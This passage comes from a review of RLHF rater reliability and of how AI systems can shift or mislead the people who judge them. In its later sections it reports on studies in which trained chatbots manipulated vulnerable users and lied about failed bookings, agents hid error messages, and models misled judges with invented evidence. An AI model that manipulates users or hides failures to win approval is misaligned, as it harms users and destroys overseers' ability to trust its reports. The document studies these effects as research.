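For these results, the researchers sorted prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much a person's ratings varied within each theme, instead of relying on repeated questions. They divided this by the variation expected for prompts picked at random from all those the person had rated. A lower ratio counted as more consistent.

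But prompts within a theme can differ in how harmful they are. Suppose one rater gives five prompts about privacy 95 points each, while another gives them 95, 80, 60, 40 and 20. The first rater looks more consistent and has a higher average, but the second may be drawing finer distinctions. This could explain some or all of the link between consistency and strictness.

The 18.6% figure also needs careful reading. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote, counting a rating above 50 as a vote for "harmful". According to an appendix, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted, and on 11 when only the less consistent half did. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two, since 28 would be 18.6% of about 150 prompts. In that case, removing only the less consistent raters would change about 11% of verdicts. Using a random half of the raters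 would also change some close verdicts, so a fair test would compare the results with that baseline.

Nobody retrained a reward model on the filtered ratings, and Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering or weighting would improve one. Their results are good evidence that some ratings depend on wording or chance, but not that RLHF models learn badly distorted values as a result.

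### Moral judgments over two weeks

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, designed a study to measure the stability of people's answers. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, expected years of life gained, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and swapped the patients between left and right to make the repeats harder to recognise. They analysed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

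People departed from their own most common answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the question. Two answers from the same person would differ more often than this. Someone who departs from their usual answer 20% of the time would give different answers on two occasions 32% of the time. People were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the features were evenly divided. They also tended to be less consistent if they used more features or took longer to answer.

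The researchers fitted a separate model of each person's choices in each session. A person's models agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (a correlation of −0.12). The researchers also divided people into four groups by whether their answers to the repeated questions were more or less stable than the median, and whether their fitted models were. A neural network based on the Bradley–Terry formula had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were less stable on both measures than for the 147 who were more stable on both. For a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices together, the difference was 5 points.

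Some of this extra error is unavoidable. If someone gives their usual answer to a question 80% of the time, no model can predict more than 80% of their answers to it. But for the people who were unstable in both ways, predictions got worse over time in three of the four tests, which suggests that their way of deciding was also changing.

Keswani and colleagues distinguish legitimate moral change from noise. If a rater reflects on difficult cases and decides that dependent children matter more, their moral view has changed, and a system should follow the new view. It should disregard a change that occurs because the rater was tired and ignored half the features.

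In two of the groups, people gradually relied on fewer features, either because they had worked out what mattered to them or because they had become bored. As with the drifting labels discussed earlier, choices alone often can't show which explanation is right. Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons, although people may not know why their answers changed.

In the study, members of the public made imaginary decisions, and about two-thirds of those who passed the attention checks did not complete three sessions. People comparing ordinary chatbot answers may change their choices more often or less often than these participants did. But the study does show that people change their minds about important moral questions within days, even without new facts about the patients.

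### Chatbot answers and everyday preferences

A small retest used a task closer to ordinary reward modelling. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two chatbot answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. One answer used stored information about them and the other didn't. Three days later, ten of them repeated a total of 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before in 51 comparisons (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

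People could also answer "about the same", so some of the changes may have been from a slight preference to a tie. The difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. Even if all 75 comparisons were independent, a difference this large would occur about 17% of the time with no real effect.

Retests also help estimate how accurate a reward model can be. Suppose raters choose between two options and repeat 74% of their choices. If about half of the choices are firm and the rest are guesses, no model can predict more than 74% of the labels. If raters instead choose the option they favor with the same probability in every comparison, the limit is about 85%. The reward model in this study predicted 72.8% of strong preferences, so it could be close to the limit or about 12 points below it. Without retests, a developer can't tell whether errors come from the model or from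 the raters.

Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) collected a larger set of repeated ratings for *HorizonBench*. Over 13 weeks, 160 people completed seven surveys about everyday preferences, such as food, daily routines and attitudes to risk. They also named an experience planned for the next two weeks, rated six preferences it might affect, and rated these again at the next survey. After 17.5% of the 470 events that took place or were under way, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. With a threshold of one point, the figure was 70%.

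It is unclear how much of this movement the events caused. Ratings might have moved nearly as much in two uneventful weeks, and the published estimate excludes cancelled and postponed events, which could have provided a comparison. The participants are unusually relevant because 87% of them worked in data annotation or AI training. They often gave different ratings two weeks apart, though the questions were about their own lives and not about a chatbot's answers.

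### Raters under strain

Tiredness or distress could shift many raters' answers in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that raters under sustained psychological strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. There is no direct evidence for this yet. The argument relies on reports about content moderators, who may see violent or abusive material all day with little support. Some companies that employ moderators also employ people to compare chatbot answers, but it isn't known how often the same workers do both jobs or whether the strain affects their labels.

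Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show why such an effect could survive in a large dataset. If a fraction f of labels comes from raters under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing the comforting answer by δ, then

observed preference rate = original rate + f × δ.

For example, suppose strain affects 20% of labels and, in those labels, raises the chance that the rater chooses the comforting answer by 15 percentage points. An even split would become 53% to 47%, and the reward model would score the comforting answer 0.12 points higher. This error is systematic, so it doesn't average out over many labels.

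Shared conditions also make a dataset less informative than its size suggests. Suppose 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and answers within a group have a correlation of 0.1. Their labels are as informative as those of about 48 independent raters. This correlation makes a shift harder to measure but doesn't change its average size. A shift can occur even if raters' errors are independent.

If the hypothesis is right, preferences will drift during a work session, especially after distressing prompts, and raters with more exposure to such material will favour validation more. A company could test this with its own records, but it would have to rule out changes in the topics, instructions and models that raters saw as the cause. Repeating the same comparisons at the start and end of a shift would be a cleaner test, although raters might remember their earlier answers.

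### Which labels can a developer trust?

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that labels are probably stable when one answer is clearly better than the other. The kidney study supports this, since people were most consistent on the easiest questions. But developers also need labels for difficult cases. And in the small retest of chatbot answers, even strong preferences changed about a quarter of the time.

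Raters can change many of their answers at random without changing which response scores higher. If 30% of labels are coin flips and the rest favour response A 73% of the time, 66% of all labels still favour A. The score gap shrinks from 1 to 0.67, but A still scores higher. Some gaps may shrink more than others, though. If raters guess more often about tax advice than about tone, reward gaps for tax advice will shrink more, and training will put relatively more weight on tone.

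A developer could keep only strong preferences, as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did for its main analysis. This left 291 of the 673 comparisons in which people had expressed a preference. Strong preferences may be more repeatable, but they can still depend on the form of the question. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, students rated the strength of their choices from 1 to 4. When they chose the safer bet, their ratings averaged 3.10 if they later put a higher price on the other bet and 3.06 if they didn't. Discarding slight preferences also removes most of the evidence about small differences in quality.

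Response times are another possible signal. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers and had 300 people reveal it with the mouse as they read. Raters agreed with each other less when they spent longer reading, but more when they went back to reread an answer. In the kidney study, slower responses also tended to be less stable. A slow response may therefore indicate a difficult question, but a quick one could be a confident judgment or a guess. Among people in the kidney study who often contradicted themselves, those whose priorities also kept shifting answered faster than those whose priorities stayed the same.

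Repeated questions measure stability more directly. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that 5% to 8% of each rater's work should be repeats, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, 500 repeats at 50 cents each add $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to identify someone who answers almost at random but too few to rank raters precisely. If a rater gives the same answer on 80% of 20 repeats, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points. Simple repeats also can't detect someone who consistently misreads the instructions. Detecting that requires reworded questions or interviews. The most thorough version of the scheme adds at least 50% to the cost.

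Dropping inconsistent raters could change whose standards the model learns. In PluriHarms, it would leave a stricter group, who may or may not be right. Developers may do better to use repeats to find bad questions. When Ghafouri and colleagues modelled their measure of inconsistency, differences between harm themes accounted for more than four times as much variance as differences between raters, and traits such as age, education and politics predicted almost none of it. Their measure has the weaknesses described above, but if the pattern holds for true repeats, rewriting the questions that most raters answer inconsistently would do more good than screening the raters.

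## What if the system changes what people want?

The preferences in the last section mostly changed for reasons other than the system's influence. But a system that interacts with the people who judge it can also change their preferences. It can then raise its score by leading people to want what it already provides, as well as by giving them more of what they want. Reward modelling treats the score r(A) as fixed, so it can't distinguish between these two ways of raising it.

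*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction may learn that soothing her worries works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up happily eating badly, which would have horrified her at the start. Whether the assistant served her well depends on whether we judge it by her original preferences or her later ones.

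### Letting the judge change

Reinforcement learning usually relies on the Markov decision process, a model with situations s, actions a, probabilities for what follows each action, and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues' dynamic-reward version (DR-MDP) adds the person's cognitive state θ, which covers anything that affects how the person judges, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. It also changes two parts of the model:

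T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) = the probability that action a leads to situation s′ and cognitive state θ′,

R_θ(s, a, s′) = the score that a person in state θ gives to that step.

An action can now change what a person wants as well as the world. The preferences a person has at any time can also be used to judge any step, so someone can object today to a future in which they are manipulated and happy about it.

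A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy earns the highest expected total reward under every R_θ the person could come to hold. Carroll and colleagues point out that you would still have to decide which θ to use to score each step even if you avoided the new notation by making θ part of the situation and using one reward function.

### The conspiracy example

At each step, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which makes or keeps him a believer, or do nothing, which returns him to his original state. In his original state, Bob rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100 and the system doing nothing at 10. As a believer, he rates being shown them at 100 and the system doing nothing at −100.

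Suppose the system maximises the sum of Bob's scores as he gives them. The first conspiracy theory costs 100 points because Bob isn't yet a believer, and each later one earns 100. Over H steps, influence earns −100 + 100 × (H − 1), while doing nothing earns 10 × H. With two steps, doing nothing wins by 20 to 0. With three, influence wins by 100 to 30, and its lead keeps growing. The totals for ten steps show why the case is normatively ambiguous:

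| Who scores the ten steps | Do nothing throughout | Influence throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 100 | −1,000 |
| Believer Bob | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 100 | 800 |

Carroll and colleagues argue that even if these numbers are right, concluding that converting Bob is best assumes that the scores of different selves are comparable, which philosophers dispute. Each version of Bob could also exaggerate his scores to outweigh the other's.

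Preference labels can't settle the matter because they show only the differences between scores. If you subtract 100 from both of the believer's scores, he still prefers conspiracy theories by 200 points and makes the same choices. But ten steps of influence now total −100 instead of 800, so doing nothing is better.

The same numbers also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana doesn't want the nudge, but energised Diana is glad of it and wants more. Many people who side with the original Bob would side with the energised Diana. The two cases have the same mathematical structure, so any rule that uses only that structure has to treat them alike.

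### Initial preferences and Parfit's poet

Judging everything by the preferences a person had at the start is not necessarily safer. A system that learned its reward from the original Bob would leave him alone, but if it learned from Bob the believer, its best policy would be to keep showing him conspiracy theories and to reconvert him if he ever drifted away. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. It can happen when a developer fits a reward model once and then trains a system to maximise it over a long interaction. Periodic retraining may not help, because Bob would still be a believer and would ask for the same thing again.

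Optimising for a person's initial preferences can also lead a system to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), by the philosopher Derek Parfit. In their version, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, and an AI assistant could motivate him to become one. As a poet, he would dislike the life and score each step at −10. An assistant optimising for his initial preferences would still keep him writing.

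Carroll and colleagues conclude from Parfit's work and their own that there may be no definitive best policy when preferences change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites two other philosophers, L. A. Paul and Richard Pettigrew. Paul argues that some experiences transform people in ways they can't foresee, so a system that held people to their current values might deprive them of those experiences. Pettigrew proposes that people choose using a weighted combination of the values of their past, present and future selves.

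Pettigrew's proposal still requires someone to choose the weights. If the two Bobs count equally over ten steps, influence scores 0 and doing nothing scores −450. Doing nothing scores higher only if the original Bob gets more than about 65% of the weight. It is also unclear how much weight to give a believer who will exist only if the system creates him.

### Eight possible targets

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to define what the system should maximise. The table shows what the best policy would do under each definition when Bob starts as a non-believer and when Derek starts out wanting to be a poet.

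| Target | Whose preferences count | Converts Bob? | Pushes Derek into poetry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each step | Yes, beyond two steps | No |
| Final | The person's at the end | Yes | Yes |
| Initial | The person's at the start | No | Yes |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | No | Yes |
| Myopic | The person's now, counting only the next step | No | Yes |
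| Privileged | One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each step, with no change to how they evolve | No | No |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could reach | No | No |

The first six targets can all permit unwanted influence. The final target is the most permissive, because it ignores what the person thought beforehand. Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to the final target, since raters judge an answer after it has had a chance to sway them. RLHF also resembles the myopic target because it usually scores one answer at a time. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks are closest to the real-time target.

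The last two targets avoid these failures by forbidding nearly everything. ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose, accepts a policy only if

expected total under R_θ with the policy ≥ expected total under R_θ with no action, for every reachable θ.

Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be made better for one version of the person without making it worse for another. This permits influence that every version welcomes. But if one version objects to everything the system might do, as in Bob's and Diana's cases, the only acceptable policy is to do nothing.

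For some systems, it isn't clear what doing nothing means. A news feed has to show something, so its designers must choose a baseline before they can measure its influence on what people want.

### Looking further ahead

The incentive to influence people also depends on the planning horizon, the number of steps over which a system adds up reward. A short horizon rules out influence that takes many steps, and it may end before the system regains the reward it gave up to change someone's preferences. Carroll and colleagues analyze simple settings in which one action permanently changes the person. They prove that influence becomes the best policy at a long enough horizon if the average score per step after the change is higher than the best possible average without it.

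But a short horizon can also make a system ignore long-term harm. Clickbait gets clicks now but loses users' trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will show it to a trusting user, while one that plans further may not. This was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. No single horizon removes the incentive to influence users in every setting, and lengthening the horizon can create the incentive and then remove it. In one example that Carroll and colleagues construct, influence becomes possible at a horizon of 2 but is the best policy only from 6 to 15.

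### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training alone would lead a model to influence users in harmful ways. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had safety training, on positive and negative feedback from users simulated by language models. In each round, they collected conversations with the latest version and trained it on the ones with especially good or bad ratings.

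The chatbot learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence and who rewarded support for these plans. It also told users that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed out of their sight. In these settings, the chatbot exploited what users already wanted or couldn't see. A third setting is closer to Bob's case. Users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking, and those who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, which made users more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues concede that this setting is unrealistic.

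They then varied the share of users who could be influenced. In therapy-style conversations, users whom the background text portrayed as gullible or dependent on the chatbot rewarded harmful encouragement, while users portrayed as independent didn't. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The targeting persisted even when the background text didn't reveal that these users were gullible.

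Safeguards worked only partly. Adding safety examples had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead talked users out of booking at all. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original chatbot and the one that targeted 2% of users.

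The experiment shows what a model can learn when some users reward harmful behaviour, but it does not measure how many real users would do so. Paid raters should be harder to target individually, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

Tomašev and colleagues use equations and simulations to study lock-in across a population. Each assistant keeps a model M of its user's values V, and at every step moves M a fraction λ of the way towards V. The assistant's influence pulls V a fraction α of the way towards M. Experience pulls V a fraction w towards E, the values that best suit current conditions. If E moves at a steady speed v, and you leave out social influence and chance, these rules imply that

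gap between E and the user's values = (v / w) × (1 + α / λ).

With α = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, the gap is six times as large as it would be without the assistant's influence. A faster-learning assistant holds its user back less, which supports Tomašev and colleagues' case for systems that keep adapting. But they assume that assistants pull users towards their earlier values, and that one set of values suits each group's conditions best. Measuring α in real life requires experiments on people.

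### Experiments on people

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI for *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned people to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. Before and after the trial, the researchers asked participants whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with AI, and whether they would choose to discuss them with a human.

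| Topics | Would choose AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Own choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Everyone used ChatGPT, so the non-personal group is the closest to a control group. Compared with that group, the share choosing AI rose about 13 percentage points more among people assigned personal topics and 11 points more among those who chose their own topics. The three groups started from different levels, although the analysis adjusted for people's initial answers. The researchers also excluded people who dropped out or rarely used the chatbot, and these people may have liked it less.

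Shi and colleagues also had 944 people share an emotional experience for five minutes with either a chatbot or a human stranger, assigned at random. In the chatbot group, 67.7% had chosen AI beforehand and 70.1% would choose it next time. In the stranger group, the share fell from 62.2% to 45.5%. The researchers conclude that talking to AI makes people more likely to choose it again, but most of the difference between the groups afterwards came from people who became more willing to choose a human after talking to a stranger.

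People also found the chatbot more supportive than they had expected, so some may have learned something about chatbots without changing what they wanted from a conversation. In a DR-MDP, both learning and a change in wants can count as a change in θ, but most people would object less to learning something true than to having their wants changed.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", that is, inclined to express emotion, joke and show an interest in the user. They then randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults a version to talk to every weekday for four weeks.

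In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference was 4 points. Yet after the month, people who had used the relationship-seeking versions were 5.8 points more interested in future AI companionship than those who had used the others. The month of use had no detectable benefit for their emotional or social health. In a separate group that had only one conversation, interest in future AI companionship a month later did not differ significantly between users of the two kinds of chatbot.

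Preference labels usually come from short encounters. Kirk and colleagues conclude that such ratings overestimate how much people will like relationship-seeking behaviour in the long run. Training on them could therefore favour behaviour that increases demand for AI companionship, even if nobody intends it to.

Two smaller studies used chatbots that were told to persuade. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate the immorality of various acts on a nine-point scale. The chatbot argued for a stricter view when a rating was below 5 and a more lenient one when it was above 5. Among the 26 people in the main comparison who had ratings in both directions, the average two weeks later had risen from 3.2 to 4.7 when the chatbot argued for strictness and fallen from 7.5 to 7.0 when it argued for leniency.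 Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people repeat them, which would produce the same pattern. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out, but the control ratings are a weak check because they started near the middle.

In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), support for defence spending rose by an average of 0.18 points after people talked to a chatbot that argued for more of it, and fell by 0.25 points after people talked to a neutral one. The difference is about 0.4 standard deviations. Views on other kinds of spending did not shift significantly.

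None of these human experiments trained a chatbot on its participants' reactions. They show that chatbots can shift some preferences, while Williams and colleagues show that training can produce harmful influence when simulated users reward it. It is still possible that ordinary training rarely produces the kinds of influence that work on people.

### Limiting influence without forbidding it

People often want to be influenced. A good teacher changes what students care about, and a therapist may help someone stop wanting to drink. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, note that moral education and public health also try to shape preferences. They argue that interactive systems always affect what people want, so developers should govern this influence instead of treating preferences as fixed. By their standard, a change in someone's values should be coherent, based on good information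 and free of manipulation. The person should also endorse the change on reflection and be more capable as a result.

Endorsement alone would not protect Bob, because he approves of his new beliefs once he holds them. The requirement for good information helps more, because it covers how he came to change his mind. It would rule out a feed that converts Bob with false claims but allow a tutor who gets a student interested in chemistry through accurate explanations. Derek's case is harder, because an assistant could encourage him to write poetry without telling him anything false.

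Any such limit also has to work during training. In the booking experiment, the filter caught lies but missed the subtler steering that replaced them. Developers could measure the effects on users directly, as Shi and colleagues and Kirk and colleagues did, by randomly assigning people different versions of a system and comparing what they want weeks later. This would show how much each version changes people's preferences, but someone would still have to judge which changes are acceptable.

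People could also say in advance which changes they would welcome. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their framework so that people can score changes in their own preferences, which the framework can't currently express directly. Diana could then agree while energised to be nudged when she is tired. But an earlier instruction can conflict with a later one. In the full version of Alice's story, she tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later asks it to ignore that instruction and order her some. She may have decided that the rule was too strict, or she may just be hungry.

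## What happens when raters cannot check what they are judging?

In the booking experiment, the simulated users made a mistake because they couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. There was nothing wrong with what they wanted, so better values would not have prevented the mistake, but seeing the tool's error message would have.

This suggests testing whether raters change a label after seeing everything that happened. If they do, the original label reflected missing information; otherwise, they want something the developer didn't intend. The labels alone can't distinguish these cases, just as they can't distinguish error from preference in general.

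The test makes most sense when there is a fact to get right. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes labels that extend the designers' own judgment, labels that serve as evidence about some fact, and labels that count because the raters have the authority to decide. More information can correct a label that serves as evidence, but it helps less when the question is which of two greetings people like better.

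### A rater who sees only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a rater who sees a record of the system's behaviour, such as a log, instead of the behaviour itself. The rater considers what could have produced the record and judges it by the average reward across those possibilities:

apparent return = average total reward over what the rater thinks may have happened.

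The rater then chooses by the usual Boltzmann formula, with apparent returns in place of scores. Standard RLHF treats the apparent return as the true one, so with unlimited labels it trains the policy to maximise how good its behaviour looks to the rater.

In one of their examples, an agent has to install a driver and then a software package that needs it. The agent earns 1 point for installing the driver and another 10 for the package, but loses 5 if the package installation fails. It can also suppress error messages, and loses 1 more point if it hides a failure this way. If a log shows only the driver, the agent may have stopped there, for a return of 1, or failed to install the package and hidden the errors, for a return of −5. A rater who thinks these are equally likely estimates the return as −2. If the agent leaves the error messages visible, the rater can see that the return is −4.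 Hiding a failure therefore raises the rater's estimate by 2 points, even though it lowers the actual return by 1.

The table applies their formulas to two situations. In the first, the package installs successfully 50% of the time, and the rater thinks there is a 50% chance that a log showing only the driver hides a failure. In the second, the package installs successfully 10% of the time, and the rater puts that chance at 90%.

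| What the agent does | True return (50%, 50%) | Apparent return (50%, 50%) | True return (10%, 90%) | Apparent return (10%, 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installs the driver and stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries the package, reports errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries the package, hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

With the trusting rater, RLHF selects the agent that hides errors, although open reporting is better. With the suspicious rater, the agent should stop after installing the driver, but the rater is too likely to mistake stopping for a hidden failure, so RLHF selects an agent that openly attempts an installation that will probably fail. This loses 3.5 points and does little except show that the agent is hiding nothing.

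Lang and colleagues call these failures deceptive inflation and overjustification. Both definitions compare a policy with the truly best one. A policy shows deceptive inflation if the rater overestimates it more on average and it looks better. It shows overjustification if the rater underestimates it less on average and its true return is lower. Neither definition requires the system to intend anything.

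They prove that if each course of events always produces the same record, any policy that RLHF selects in place of a better one must show at least one of these failures. The reason is simple:

apparent return = true return + overestimate − underestimate.

If the selected policy looks better than the best policy but is worse, then either the overestimate has grown or the underestimate has shrunk.

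In the first situation, the agent would no longer gain from hiding errors if the rater believed that more than five in six such logs conceal a failure. A rater who knew exactly how the agent behaved would be this suspicious, because an agent that always hides its errors produces this log only when it has failed. Lang and colleagues show that a perfect reasoner with this knowledge would, on average, judge every policy correctly. But the policy changes during training, so raters would have to keep updating their beliefs to match.

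### When the true reward can be recovered

A developer who knew what raters believed could include those beliefs in the formula used to fit the labels. The labels would then determine the true return, up to a constant, unless some change to the rewards averaged out to zero under the rater's beliefs for every possible record.

The driver example fails this condition. A log showing that the package was installed looks the same whether or not the agent was suppressing errors. Suppose the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely. Adding 100 points to the reward for every success with errors suppressed, and subtracting 100 from every other success, would then leave all the labels unchanged. A learner with a perfect model of the rater could therefore still conclude that suppressing errors is highly desirable.

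The condition holds in another example, where an agent installs one package and may then install a second. A successful second installation leaves no trace in the log, so when the log shows nothing, the agent could have stopped after the first package or installed both. But the value of stopping is known from other logs, so the value of a silent success can be worked out from the average of the two cases.

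Lang and colleagues simulated four cases in which standard RLHF chose the wrong policy. A learner that knew the rater's beliefs found the best policy in three of the four, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck. They also prove that when the condition holds, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns.

Finding out what raters believe is harder. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) simplifies the problem by describing beliefs in terms of a few features of the AI's behaviour rather than every possible sequence of events. The paper acknowledges that nobody has a list of the features people use.

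### Approval without accuracy

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs, allowing three minutes per answer and ten per program. The judges could consult the passage or run their own tests, and they were paid more for being right.

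For the reading task, the researchers trained two models, one using a reward model built from judgments of similar arguments and the other using a reward model built from general chatbot preferences. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded the model for writing programs that passed the two easiest tests. In all three cases, approval rose while true accuracy barely improved.

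| | Reading, specialised reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Judges' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that judges accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first column, the judges' accuracy fell below chance. They spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs as on the originals, so they hadn't become careless. The trained models generally argued more consistently for wrong answers, supported them with more convincing but selective or invented evidence, and wrote faulty programs that were harder to read and passed simple tests. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often.

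In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll question how realistic this training was. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and Carroll also worked on the booking experiment. But they found that the training code cut the passages to under 500 tokens, which, by GPT-4o's assessment, made 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward models were not given the passage at all. The policy could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and the reward models had no way to reward correctness.

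They then repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but removed the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The missing passages therefore explain why the model didn't improve, but the original decline in accuracy also seems to have depended on the older model or how it was prompted. They also found that the code had cut off about a third of the programming problem descriptions, but they did not rerun the programming experiment or the human study.

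In a reply published with an earlier version of the critique, the original team say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check it. They add that many training systems cut off long texts. This is a reasonable way to study raters who can't see enough, but the original paper did not mention it and presented the set-up as standard practice. The human results still show that people accepted more wrong outputs from these models, but they are weak evidence of how often ordinary training has this effect.

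Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *RLHS* when they trained shopping assistants on feedback from simulated customers. The assistants could see each product's features, but the customers could not. Customers gave their ratings right after the conversation, before finding out whether the product met their needs. During training, their satisfaction rose, but the true value of their purchases fell so far that they would have done better to buy nothing.

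Liang and colleagues then had a language model simulate what would happen after the purchase, and showed customers this outcome before they rated the advice. This time, both satisfaction and true value rose. Even an inaccurate simulation can help, because it doesn't depend on what the assistant told the customer, so the assistant gains nothing by raising false hopes. This works best when the outcome soon becomes obvious, as when a television turns out to have the wrong resolution. It would be harder to apply to career advice.

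### How accurate are raters on difficult outputs?

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed AI systems in which 74% relied primarily on human evaluation.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested paid online workers on fact-checking. The workers judged 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini, and the researchers compared their verdicts with high-quality reference labels. Individual workers were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict on each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. An AI fact-checker with a search engine scored 87.7%.

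Experts can do worse on harder material. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in long AI-written research reports. Each specialist had published in the field and had proposed the questions behind the reports. The researchers hid claims with known answers among the others and warned the specialists to expect hidden tests. The specialists judged 60.8% of these claims correctly.

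This figure shows that specialists missed many realistic errors, even in their own fields and with a financial reason to be careful. They also reported high confidence in their answers. The figure doesn't measure how well experts judge ordinary claims, because 120 of the 143 test claims contained planted errors. Someone who rejected every claim would have scored about 84%.

Agents add another difficulty, because raters have to decide what to check as well as whether it is correct. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised a coding agent whose work sometimes contained a defect that produced no error message. In 23 of 71 such cases, their checks, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its own solution, were too general to be likely to find the defect. Some people saw evidence of the defect and still missed it. Performance improved in the second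 round, so practice may help.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that people who followed an agent's steps on screen missed small errors with large effects. The researchers then designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final judgments were not meaningfully more accurate, so measuring only speed and confidence would have made the interface look successful.

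Wrong answers can seem more plausible than right ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people agreed with 78.2% of a chatbot's wrong answers and 67.2% of its right ones, and spent less time on the wrong ones. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so these rates aren't typical. But a policy can earn more reward by misleading raters on questions like these.

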